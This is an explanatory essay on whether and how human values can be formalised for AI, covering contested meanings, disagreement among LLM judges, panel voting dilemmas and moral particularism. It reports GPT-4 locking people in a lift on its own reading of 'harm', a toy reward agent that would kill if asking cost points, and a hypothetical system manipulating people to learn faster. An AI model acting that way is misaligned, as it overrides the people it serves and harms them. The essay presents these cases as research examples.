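Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe earlier work that uses lp-regression to move between "maximum utility" and "maximum fairness". The median fits maximum utility because it has the smallest total distance, and the midpoint fits maximum fairness because it does best by the least satisfied person. A developer who picks p therefore makes a moral choice, which here changes the assistant from a flatterer into a harsh critic. No weighted sum can select the gentle policy, so none of the three compromises does.

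The methods also differ in how easily people can manipulate them. If the third person exaggerates and asks for 1.0, the midpoint rises to 0.6 and the mean to 0.47, while the median stays at 0.2. But the median would also stay at 0.2 if that person sincerely wanted 0.3, so it doesn't reflect how strongly the minority feels.

All three methods assume that people mean the same thing by the value they are weighing. If the third person means something different by honesty, then 0.43 averages answers to two different questions.

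### When the meaning is in dispute

Some disagreements about meaning end once people notice they are using a word in two senses. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that others, such as disputes about art and democracy, can go on indefinitely even though both sides have respectable arguments.

Gallie imagines a championship in a game like skittles, with no points and no referees. The champions are whichever team plays best. One team bowls for speed, another for direction and another for spin, and although every throw needs some of each, each team's supporters insist that theirs are the true champions.

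People use a concept of this kind to praise an achievement. The achievement has several parts, which people can reasonably rank in different orders. What counts as doing it well can also change with circumstances, in ways that nobody can predict. Each side knows that others use the word differently, and defends its own use against theirs.

People who disagree about a value might simply be confused, using one word for different things. Gallie's test is whether their uses of the word all developed by imitating the same exemplar, a person or tradition that everyone accepts as showing what the value means. If they did, the people are arguing about one thing. Ben and his critics might pass this test if they all admire the same trustworthy friend, whom Ben remembers for never telling a lie and the others for always speaking up. The Swiss train passengers' "comfort" looks more like two needs, fewer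 changes and more frequent trains, which a designer could score separately.

Philosophers still dispute whether any concept strictly meets Gallie's conditions, but a designer can use the weaker point that a dispute about a value's meaning is often a dispute about how important its parts are. Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomy can represent such a dispute. Honesty would have two branches, "say nothing false" and "volunteer what matters". Ben would give the second branch an importance near zero and his critics would give it a high one, so they could share one taxonomy, like the two communities in the mutual-aid app.

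Splitting a value into parts cannot permanently settle disagreements about what it means, because the concepts Gallie described are open to change. Before chatbots, few people had to decide whether honesty requires a machine to say that it is a machine. A diagram of honesty from that time would have no branch for this question, and people who agreed on every existing branch could still disagree about the new one.

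### Do people nearly agree on meanings?

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues justify using one grounding for everybody by assuming a "near-consensus on the meaning of values" in human societies and in many fields, such as medicine. They also need this assumption to compare groups, because two groups' weights for safety are comparable only if safety means the same to both.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that people share the same definition, or grounding, of each value, though they acknowledge that this may not hold in multicultural societies. Their experiments could not test the assumption because the researchers supplied the groundings themselves. The program perfectly reproduced the definitions they wrote for the Swiss train passengers, with a coherence of 1, but that doesn't show whether the passengers would have accepted those definitions.

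Coherence could test whether people read a value the same way if real people answered the questions about it. If 60 per cent of people call one route safer and 40 per cent choose the other, no shared grounding can match more than 60 per cent of the answers about that pair. The average size of the majority across pairs therefore sets a ceiling on coherence. A low ceiling means that people disagree, and a score well below the ceiling means that the program has learned badly.

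Some direct evidence now comes from medicine. *What Does the AI Doctor Value?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) presents 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two defensible options. In one, a doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. Holding the patient promotes beneficence and non-maleficence but violates autonomy and justice. When physicians labelled which values each option promotes or violates, they agreed only 59 per cent of the time. Their agreement was 0.53 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

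That is far from a near-consensus, in the field that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues chose as their example. Some of the disagreement may be about facts, since two doctors who define harm identically can still disagree about whether a patient would come to harm if released. The labels also concern hard cases, and doctors probably agree much more about ordinary ones. But a model of values is most useful in hard cases, and a developer who collected these labels would get the same disagreement whatever its cause.

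Disagreement about labels also changes the weights that researchers infer. Chandak and colleagues asked 25 US physicians and 12 language models to choose an option in each dilemma, then estimated each one's weights from

log-odds of choosing an option = sum of (weight × difference in labels)

A label counts as +1 if the option promotes the value, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. Suppose holding the patient promotes non-maleficence and releasing them violates it, so the hold scores 2 higher than release on that value, and suppose it scores 2 lower on autonomy. A panel that chooses the hold 27 per cent of the time has log-odds of −1. If its weight for autonomy is 1, its weight for non-maleficence must be 0.5, because 2 × 0.5 − 2 × 1 = −1. Now suppose another physician labels release as neutral on non-maleficence, so the hold scores only 1 higher. The same choices then imply a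 weight of 1, and the panel seems to care about avoiding harm as much as autonomy rather than half as much.

The same thing happened in the study when the researchers replaced the original labels with the physicians' own. Only 6 of the 12 models kept the same top value, and only 2 kept the same ranking of all four. The models that had been closest to the physicians mostly stayed closest, so comparisons between models and physicians depend less on the labels than statements such as "this model puts autonomy first" do.

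### Judges who read one text differently

Written rules do not remove the problem, because somebody has to interpret them. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. An earlier passenger told GPT-4 that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus, so it locked a couple in the lift for their own safety. It later released them, reasoning that keeping them longer might do more harm than good. Under a narrower reading of "harm", it would have let them out at once.

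To measure how common such differences are, He and colleagues turned 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution into rules and had five open models judge whether the replies in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, the models were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, on recognising universal equality and on desiring only humanity's benefit, they were not unanimous in more than 85 per cent.

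These figures make the judges look more divided than they are, because a single dissenter is enough for a conversation to count as a disagreement. If each of five judges independently departed from the usual reading 13 per cent of the time, about half of the conversations would have a dissenter. Reaching 85 per cent would require a departure rate of nearly a third, which is a serious problem for a component that supplies training signals. Some of the disagreement probably comes from applying a rule where it is irrelevant. For example, a judge asked whether a bread recipe "clearly recognises" a right to equality could reasonably answer either way.

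All five judges tended to read the rules broadly, but how strongly they did so varied by model and by rule. He and colleagues then borrowed two remedies from American law.

The first was to tell the judges how to interpret the rules. Courts use principles of interpretation called canons, and the researchers turned twelve of them into instructions, such as reading a rule narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, the judges usually agreed with each other more when they were given an instruction. The improvement varied by rule, and only a few of the instructions helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

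The other remedy was to rewrite the rules, as government agencies do when a law is vague. The researchers simulated twelve readers by giving one judge model each of the twelve instructions in turn. They then trained or prompted a smaller model to revise the rules until the readers agreed. They measured disagreement from 0, when all the readers agree, to 1, when they split evenly. Disagreement on a rule about torture and slavery fell from 0.265 to 0.027.

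The old rule required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture, and the new one requires them not to "promote or condone" it. (The paper's list of rules shows the change in this direction, but its discussion reverses it.) A reply giving a bread recipe satisfies the new rule, but a strict reader could say it fails the old one because it doesn't oppose torture. The readers agree more on the new rule because it requires less. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but an assistant that stays neutral when a user defends torture might pass the new rule and fail the old one.

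Results from Clifford and colleagues help separate different readings of a principle from plain inconsistency. They had six language models vote on which of two replies better fits a given principle. When two different models agreed that the principle applied, they chose the same reply 72 per cent of the time. A single model that voted twice agreed with itself only 80.5 per cent of the time. So about 20 of the 28 points of disagreement between models would appear even if the same model voted twice. Developers can reduce that part by asking a model several times and taking the majority answer. The other eight or so points reflect real differences in how the models read the text, which asking the same model repeatedly will not remove.

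### Accepting every condition and denying the conclusion

Using a panel of judges seems an obvious remedy, but a panel can contradict itself even when every member is consistent. Suppose a reply violates a rule if the user needed a missing fact and the reply encouraged the user to rely on the budget without it. Three judges consider the praise for the café:

| | Did the user need the fact? | Did the reply encourage reliance? | Was there a violation? |
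|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Judge 2 thinks that praising a menu is not endorsing a budget. Judge 3 thinks the user already knows the rent and left it on another sheet. Both views are reasonable, but together they produce a majority that accepts each condition and a majority that denies there was a violation. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*.

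The governor blocks the reply if the panel votes on the conditions, but permits it if the panel votes on the verdict. In the second case, an auditor reading the log will find that the panel confirmed both conditions for a violation and permitted the reply anyway, which looks like a malfunction. Voting on the conditions avoids this and gives the user a reason that matches the outcome, but it blocks a reply that two of the three judges consider acceptable. A cautious operator could block whenever either vote finds a violation and accept that the governor will sometimes block too much. Operators need to choose a method before the cases arrive, or they can pick the vote that gives the result they want.

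The dilemma does not arise for a rubric that takes a weighted sum of the judges' average marks. If a yes counts as 1 and the conditions have equal weight, the three judges' totals are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.67. Averaging the marks for each condition first also gives 0.67. Training with weighted sums therefore avoids the problem, but it remains for a governor that must answer yes or no. So a training judge and a governor could use the same rule and the same panel and still reach opposite conclusions about a reply.

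The method of combining votes matters for lists of principles too. Clifford and colleagues let the most accurate applicable principle decide each comparison. The result agreed 71 per cent of the time with a language model that read the whole list, and 83 per cent of the time with a majority vote of the principles.

### One compromise for everyone

A single model takes few resources, gives auditors only one standard to check, and treats everyone alike. But if people disagree about what a value means, it applies one side's interpretation to all of them.

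In the study by Chandak and colleagues, neither option won the support of more than 70 per cent of the physicians in 24 of the 50 dilemmas. Each language model usually gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten, and its answers were no more varied on the dilemmas that divided the physicians. Patients who doubt one doctor's advice can ask another, but patients who all consult the same model will usually get the same ethical judgement, however often they ask. Most of the models had priorities within the range of the individual physicians. The four exceptions, which included GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, gave autonomy between 6 and 13 per cent of the total weight, compared with 44 per cent for the physicians as a group.

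A model could imitate the doctors' disagreement by varying its answers in the same proportions. Two patients with identical illnesses and wishes would then get different advice by chance, which is hard to defend to either of them. Chandak and colleagues discuss another possibility, a jury of several models with different priorities. This multiplies the computation needed for each answer, and somebody still has to choose the jurors and decide how to combine their votes. The discursive dilemma would also return if the jurors agreed on the reasons but not on the verdict.

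### One model for each group

Grouping people by how they weight values, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do, avoids forcing one compromise on everybody. If the groups also differ over what the values mean, each group needs its own grounding. With five values and four groups, developers would need to learn twenty reward functions instead of five, and each function would be learned from the answers of only about a quarter of the people. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues list groundings that differ between people as future work.

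Separate groundings also make the groups harder to compare. If two groups both give safety a weight of 0.4 but mean different things by it, they may not accept the same policy. A finer diagram with shared branches would help, since groups could weight "no injuries" and "no frightening manoeuvres" differently while meaning the same thing by each.

A group's choice can affect people outside it. A group of café owners might sincerely prefer an assistant that never mentions problems, but the bank that lends them money based on their budgets did not choose that standard.

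### A shared minimum with local choice above it

*Values & Norms To Align AI*, from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), deals with outsiders by dividing decisions into layers. The whole world would agree on a few minimum norms, as it does on basic human rights. These norms would include bans on building certain highly capable systems. States or bodies such as the European Union would set fuller standards for their own members, and individuals, groups and companies would decide the rest. In the café case, a national rule might forbid assistants to hide major costs from lenders, while each user might choose how bluntly the assistant speaks.

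This arrangement works well when people give values different weights, as long as they all respect the minimum. It works less well when people disagree about meanings, since they may all sign the same minimum and understand it differently, as can happen with human rights language. He and colleagues' judges were divided over a rule on universal equality in more than 85 per cent of conversations, and that is the sort of principle a global minimum would contain. Negotiators often choose broad wording because each side can read its own view into it. An AI system has to act on one reading, so the disagreement returns when a judge applies the principle.

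Minimum rules that programs can check, such as a ban on transferring someone's money without their confirmation, would avoid much of this disagreement. These rules don't cover most of what people mean by equality or dignity, which the layers above them would have to handle.

### Clarification by decided cases

Courts have faced disputes over general wording for centuries, and they settle much of its meaning one case at a time. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that judges and aligned AI models share the task of applying general language to situations its writers did not foresee. A judge starts with the rules, looks for patterns in earlier decisions and gives reasons for the new decision, which guides later judges. Caputo draws on the legal theorists Ronald Dworkin, who stressed the principles behind the law, and Cass Sunstein, who stressed reasoning by analogy. Some AI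 researchers already use collections of decided cases to guide models.

Suppose a panel rules that the assistant misled the café owner by ignoring the rent missing from a budget. The next budget leaves out the owner's salary. One judge says that a salary is a major cost like rent, so the ruling applies. Another says that rent is a bill the owner must pay, while an owner can choose to go without a salary. The first ruling supports both arguments. Once the panel decides the second case and explains why, later judges have a narrower question to answer, and the people affected can see which reading it chose.

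People can accept a decision like this without agreeing on a definition of honesty, which is the main advantage of using cases when meanings differ. Cases also handle the unpredictable circumstances Gallie describes better than a fixed diagram does, because a panel can add a decision whenever something new comes up. But because new circumstances keep arising, cases cannot settle a contested concept completely. Gallie noted that someone's proper use of such a concept in one situation is no sure guide to their next use of it. Caputo likewise says that when earlier decisions support several outcomes equally, a judge has to choose by appealing to justice, policy or principle, so cases don't remove the need to appeal to values.

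The method also needs institutions that AI developers mostly lack. He and colleagues point out that courts must follow earlier rulings, that higher courts review lower ones, and that legislatures answer to voters. In current training methods, a model's reading of a principle becomes part of the reward without anyone recording or reviewing it. A developer could start by publishing disputed cases with the reasons for each decision, and by letting the losing side appeal to a different panel. The panel would also have to set aside some of its decisions for testing.

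## Can human values be formalised at all?

A judge who works from decided cases still has to recognise which earlier case a new one most resembles. The philosopher McDowell (1979) argues in *Virtue and Reason* that being a good person depends on this kind of recognition, and that nobody can write it down as a set of rules.

### What a kind person knows

McDowell argues that kindness is a form of knowledge, similar to perception, because a reliably kind person's whole reason for acting kindly is that the situation calls for it. Being kind sometimes means letting someone be upset, for example because somebody else has a right at stake, so nobody can be fully kind without also being fair. He extends this argument to the other virtues and concludes that a good person has one general ability to see what matters in a situation.

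McDowell thinks general principles cannot express the ability to make moral judgements. If they could, we could deduce each verdict from a principle and the facts. He argues that however subtle a moral code is, cases turn up in which applying it mechanically seems wrong even to the person who wrote it. This can happen without that person changing their mind, because the code never captured their view of what is right.

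Suppose a developer tells the café assistant to point out missing costs. One user shares the first budget of their permanently closed café as a keepsake, so mentioning the missing rent would be pointless and hurtful. The developer adds an exception for closed cafés. The next user has also closed a café but plans to reuse its budget for a new one, so they need to know that the rent is missing.

McDowell uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue that judgement without a rule need not be arbitrary. A pupil told to keep adding 2 writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008 and insists that this is the same procedure. Neither the earlier answers nor the pupil's own statement of the rule could rule this out. Even in arithmetic, people agree on how to continue because they share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing. Moral judgement can rely on such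 a sense without being irrational.

This answer removes a reason for insisting that a code must exist, but it doesn't prove that none does. To argue that there is no code, McDowell relies on Aristotle's view that ethical generalisations hold only for the most part, and on the seeming implausibility of a complete code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives a counterexample to the comparison with perception: people can simply see that a sentence is ungrammatical, although grammar may follow rules. Some defenders of principles also argue that anyone who judges reliably in new situations must be responding to a limited number of considerations that interact in regular ways. Their critics reply that even wise people may fail in completely unfamiliar circumstances.

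McDowell's objection counts most against rules or rankings that claim to be complete. He explicitly rejects the kind of ranking that strict priority requires, in which concerns are ordered in advance of every predicament. He also thinks that when a courageous person has reason to stay, danger is "silenced", meaning that it is then no reason to run away, rather than a reason that is outweighed. In a sum with fixed weights, by contrast, danger always subtracts something.

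The objection doesn't apply to a ban on payments above 1,000 euros, because such a ban isn't meant to capture a value. It also doesn't rule out learning from examples. McDowell describes pupils who see a few cases, hear some talk about why each answer was right, and then go on to new cases on their own. A language model acting as judge learns in an outwardly similar way, so the objection is a greater problem for stating values in readable form than for computing judgments about them. The model might judge a new case correctly even though nobody could state the principle behind its verdict. It might also go wrong where people would not, because McDowell attributes human agreement to a common nature and shared ways of life, which the model may lack.

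A designer's best reply is to offer a partial model and keep revising it. Principles that usually hold can still be used to train a system and find many of its mistakes, but not to certify that it will act well in situations nobody has considered.

### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy's *particularism* goes further, because it questions whether even a single consideration always counts the same way. A seminar handout, Harvard's *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), sets out the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

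1. Ordinary facts about an action give rise to reasons for and against it, and those reasons make it right or wrong.
2. A fact that is a reason for an action in one case can be no reason, or a reason against, in another. Having borrowed a book from you is normally a reason to return it to you, but not if you stole it from a library. Pleasure usually counts in favour of an action, but a boy's pleasure in squashing worms counts against it.
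3. No finite formula states when a fact becomes a reason, or how reasons combine into a verdict.
4. So we should not expect a finite list of moral principles without exceptions.

Dancy also supports the second step by comparing moral reasons with other kinds of reason. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. For someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe that the thing is blue. Dancy finds it incredible that moral reasons should work differently.

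One reply is to state the reasons in full. The full reason to return the book to you is that you lent it and rightfully own it, and this is a reason in every case. Dancy answers that such descriptions would grow too long to be useful for making decisions. The Harvard handout responds that it is hard to think of more than three or four extra conditions for any of his cases, and that a program could easily handle that many.

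Even if the same feature can count for a reply in one case and against it in another, a formula may still describe when it does each. Suppose h is 1 if a reply contains a joke, o is 1 if it is offensive, and each is 0 otherwise. The weighted sum 2h − 3o gives an offensive reply −1 with a joke and −3 without one, so the joke still adds 2 points. The formula 2h(1 − o) − 3o gives −3 in both cases, so the joke adds nothing. The formula 2h − 3o − 3ho gives −4 with the joke and −3 without it, so the joke makes the reply worse.

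The result is hard to read. Ten criteria form 45 pairs that might interact, and the 329 criteria that Gaebler and colleagues drew from Claude's constitution form 53,956. Most pairs probably don't interact, but someone has to find the ones that do.

Dancy's argument is therefore an objection to fixed weights on simple features. Letting the weights depend on the request, as in Laguna and colleagues' reward model, only partly answers it, because offensiveness is a feature of the reply, not the request. The objection mostly doesn't apply to governors that reason with exceptions. When the taxi company's exception suspended the ban on stopping and a free parking space restored it, the same stop changed from permitted to forbidden. *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) develops this approach in default logic, where a rule supports its conclusion unless something defeats it. In this theory, rules can also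 determine which reasons take priority in a given case. The paper applies the theory to Dancy's argument.

Dancy could reply that principles which happened to fit such shifting reasons would be "cosmic accidents". If so, we would have no ground for expecting them to fit the next case. But as Berker (2007) argues in *Particular Reasons*, giving up on any regular way of combining reasons makes it unclear what it means for a fact to count in favour of an action.

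*Virtues and rules* treats the remaining dispute as a matter of degree. Two cases that are identical in every non-moral respect must have the same moral status, so a sufficiently detailed rule always exists, and the two sides disagree about how detailed it has to be. This matters for a model that people must read and correct, because a separate rule for every case could be accurate and still teach a reader nothing.

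### Goods without an exchange rate

Another difficulty is that people can sometimes identify every consideration but not weigh them against each other, like the migrant torn between political freedom and material security. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they aren't equally good either, because a little more pay for the lawyer wouldn't settle the choice.

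As in the migrant's case, no utility function can represent this pattern. But the person may not know which career is better, and a small pay rise need not remove that doubt. In that case, a noisy utility function would be adequate.

Ruth Chang rejects both this explanation and the view that such options cannot be compared at all. In *The possibility of parity* (2002), she argues that options such as careers in accounting and skydiving can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Her "chaining argument" starts with a skydiving career so badly paid that accounting is clearly better. The pay then rises in small steps until the skydiving career is a good one. No single step could plausibly make comparable careers incomparable, so the good skydiving career must be comparable with accounting too.

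A *partial order*, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked, can reproduce Raz's example. As in the hospital project's algorithm, one option beats another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. If the legal career scores 7 for income and 3 for creativity, and the musical career scores 3 and 8, neither beats the other. Raising the legal career's income score to 7.2 makes it better than before, but it still doesn't beat the musical career. The order compares income only with income and creativity only with creativity, so it needs no common scale.

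However, no pay rise could make this lawyer's career better than the clarinettist's. A designer who finds this too cautious can use a range of weights, and rank one option higher only if it scores higher at every weight in the range. If the weight on income runs from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest on creativity, raising the lawyer's income to 7.2 leaves the two careers unranked, while raising it to 11 puts the legal career ahead at every weight. This brings back a rough exchange rate between income and creativity.

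Incommensurability is therefore a problem for single rewards, utility functions and exact weights. Reward vectors are compatible with it, and so are governors with a separate limit for each value, such as the requirement of at least 3 on both honesty and kindness. But a system with an incomplete ranking still has to act. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when several policies remain and none beats the others on every value, the values alone do not determine which one to use.

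An adviser can leave the choice of career to the user, but an agent acting alone needs a rule for choosing between options when neither ranks above the other. If the rule allows any exchange between such options, the agent could swap the improved legal career for the musical one, then swap that for the original legal career, and end up with something worse than it started with. Forbidding the agent to accept anything worse than an option it has already given up prevents this.

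### Right actions and moral reasons

McDowell says that an act is not truly kind if the person needed an outside incentive, such as a good reputation, to do it. This suggests an objection to training by reward. Acting morally means responding to the facts that make an act right, such as that someone is in danger, but a trained system responds to whatever raised its reward. The reward is not one of those facts, even if designers chose it to track them, so the system may do the right thing but not for a moral reason.

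*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) provides a vocabulary for this worry. Metanormative theory is the branch of philosophy that studies ideas such as "right", "good" and "reason" across morality, self-interest and other domains. It distinguishes right actions from *fitting* responses. For example, donating to Doctors Without Borders is a fitting response if the donor gives because people are dying, but not if they give to look good.

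Knoks and Slavkovik hold that a reinforcement learning policy can be morally right, good or fitting if it maximises a separate reward function for morality, but they criticise how researchers use rewards. A single moral reward allows only one kind of moral reason, whereas a promise and a life in danger are reasons of different kinds. Some researchers also mix moral penalties with ordinary rewards. In one Pac-Man experiment, the reward meant to discourage eating ghosts also gave credit for eating dots. Knoks and Slavkovik see no principled basis for calling the resulting behaviour moral.

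They also analyse an early example, "Cake or Death", in which an agent doesn't know whether it is right to bake people a cake or to kill them. Baking earns 1 point if baking is right, killing earns 3 if killing is right, and asking a companion reveals which is right. If both are equally likely and other outcomes earn nothing, asking first earns 2 points on average, killing at once earns 1.5, and baking at once earns 0.5, so the agent learns to ask. Knoks and Slavkovik call it "incidental" that this policy is moral, because the agent asks only to maximise its expected reward. If asking lost the agent 0.6 points, killing people without asking would earn more on average.

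Knoks and Slavkovik prefer the reward vectors of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, because separate rewards can represent different kinds of reasons. But they object to ranking those rewards in a fixed order. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations a promise may matter more than someone's welfare. They also object to treating the agent's own task as an ethical value. In their view, a car that ranks reaching its destination above its passengers' comfort is sometimes putting self-interest ahead of morality.

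The virtue-based critique by Ghasemi and Crowley asks whether good behaviour lasts when incentives, partners or circumstances change. They think that rules can guarantee compliance without building lasting habits, and that a single reward hides trade-offs and invites gaming. They propose testing agents by reversing their incentives or replacing their partners. One of the training methods they discuss adds a penalty for departing from a virtuous template:

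objective = expected reward − λ × (average squared difference from the template's action probabilities)

Suppose the template corrects the café budget 90 per cent of the time, while flattery earns 1 point and a correction earns 0. The best probability of a correction is then 0.9 − 1/(2λ), which is 0.8 when λ = 5. If flattery later earns 2 points and training continues, the probability falls to 0.7. The template makes honesty less sensitive to incentives, but the assistant still becomes less honest when flattery earns more points. Ghasemi and Crowley themselves ask whether standard reinforcement learning can avoid turning all ethical guidance back into one number.

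The best reply to the worry about motives is that past rewards don't show what guides a system now. Many children learn kindness partly through praise and later act kindly when nobody is watching. Similarly, a policy usually receives no reward after deployment. It may have learned to respond to people's needs, or only to signs that used to earn reward. The two possibilities produce the same behaviour until the signs no longer match the needs, so the tests that Ghasemi and Crowley propose are useful whatever we think about machine motives.

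Designers can also represent reasons directly, as Dargasz did with the robot on the bridge. Such a system can record which facts counted for or against an action, which a reward total doesn't show. The objection hardly affects a governor, because blocking a harmful payment doesn't require a good motive.

### The wrong level of abstraction

One objection to formalising human values comes from formal verification, in which engineers prove that a program meets a written specification, and does not depend on moral philosophy. A proof is only as good as its specification, and complex specifications are the most likely to contain mistakes. If a specification covers N concerns and each pair may interact, the proof may need about N² cases. Human values would be unusually hard to specify because they evolved without any pressure to be easy to express in code. It is also not obvious why a specification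 should privilege people over the cells that make them up or the societies they form.

The alternative is a top-level goal that doesn't mention people. The system would contain a model of people, and engineers would prove that this model helps to achieve the goal. Software verification offers a precedent. If engineers verify a program together with the compiler that translates it into machine code, their final specification need not describe the programming language. The proof still uses a description of the language, but a mistake in that description will either break the proof or make no difference to the result.

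The precedent works because the engineers already know what they want from the whole system. With AI, people would still have to use their values to choose the top-level goal and decide whether its results were acceptable. A system with such a goal would protect people only as far as that served the goal, which is the danger Byrnes saw in a machine that designs solar cells. Starting with individual people is also practical, because they are the ones who can read a specification and correct it. That doesn't settle how much the interests of animals or other beings should count.

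The warning about complexity still applies to the parts of a system that need guarantees. A ban on transferring someone's money without their confirmation refers to a person, but it requires no theory of what people value. Designers could also impose simple limits on a system while it is still learning about human values, because it might otherwise manipulate people to learn faster.
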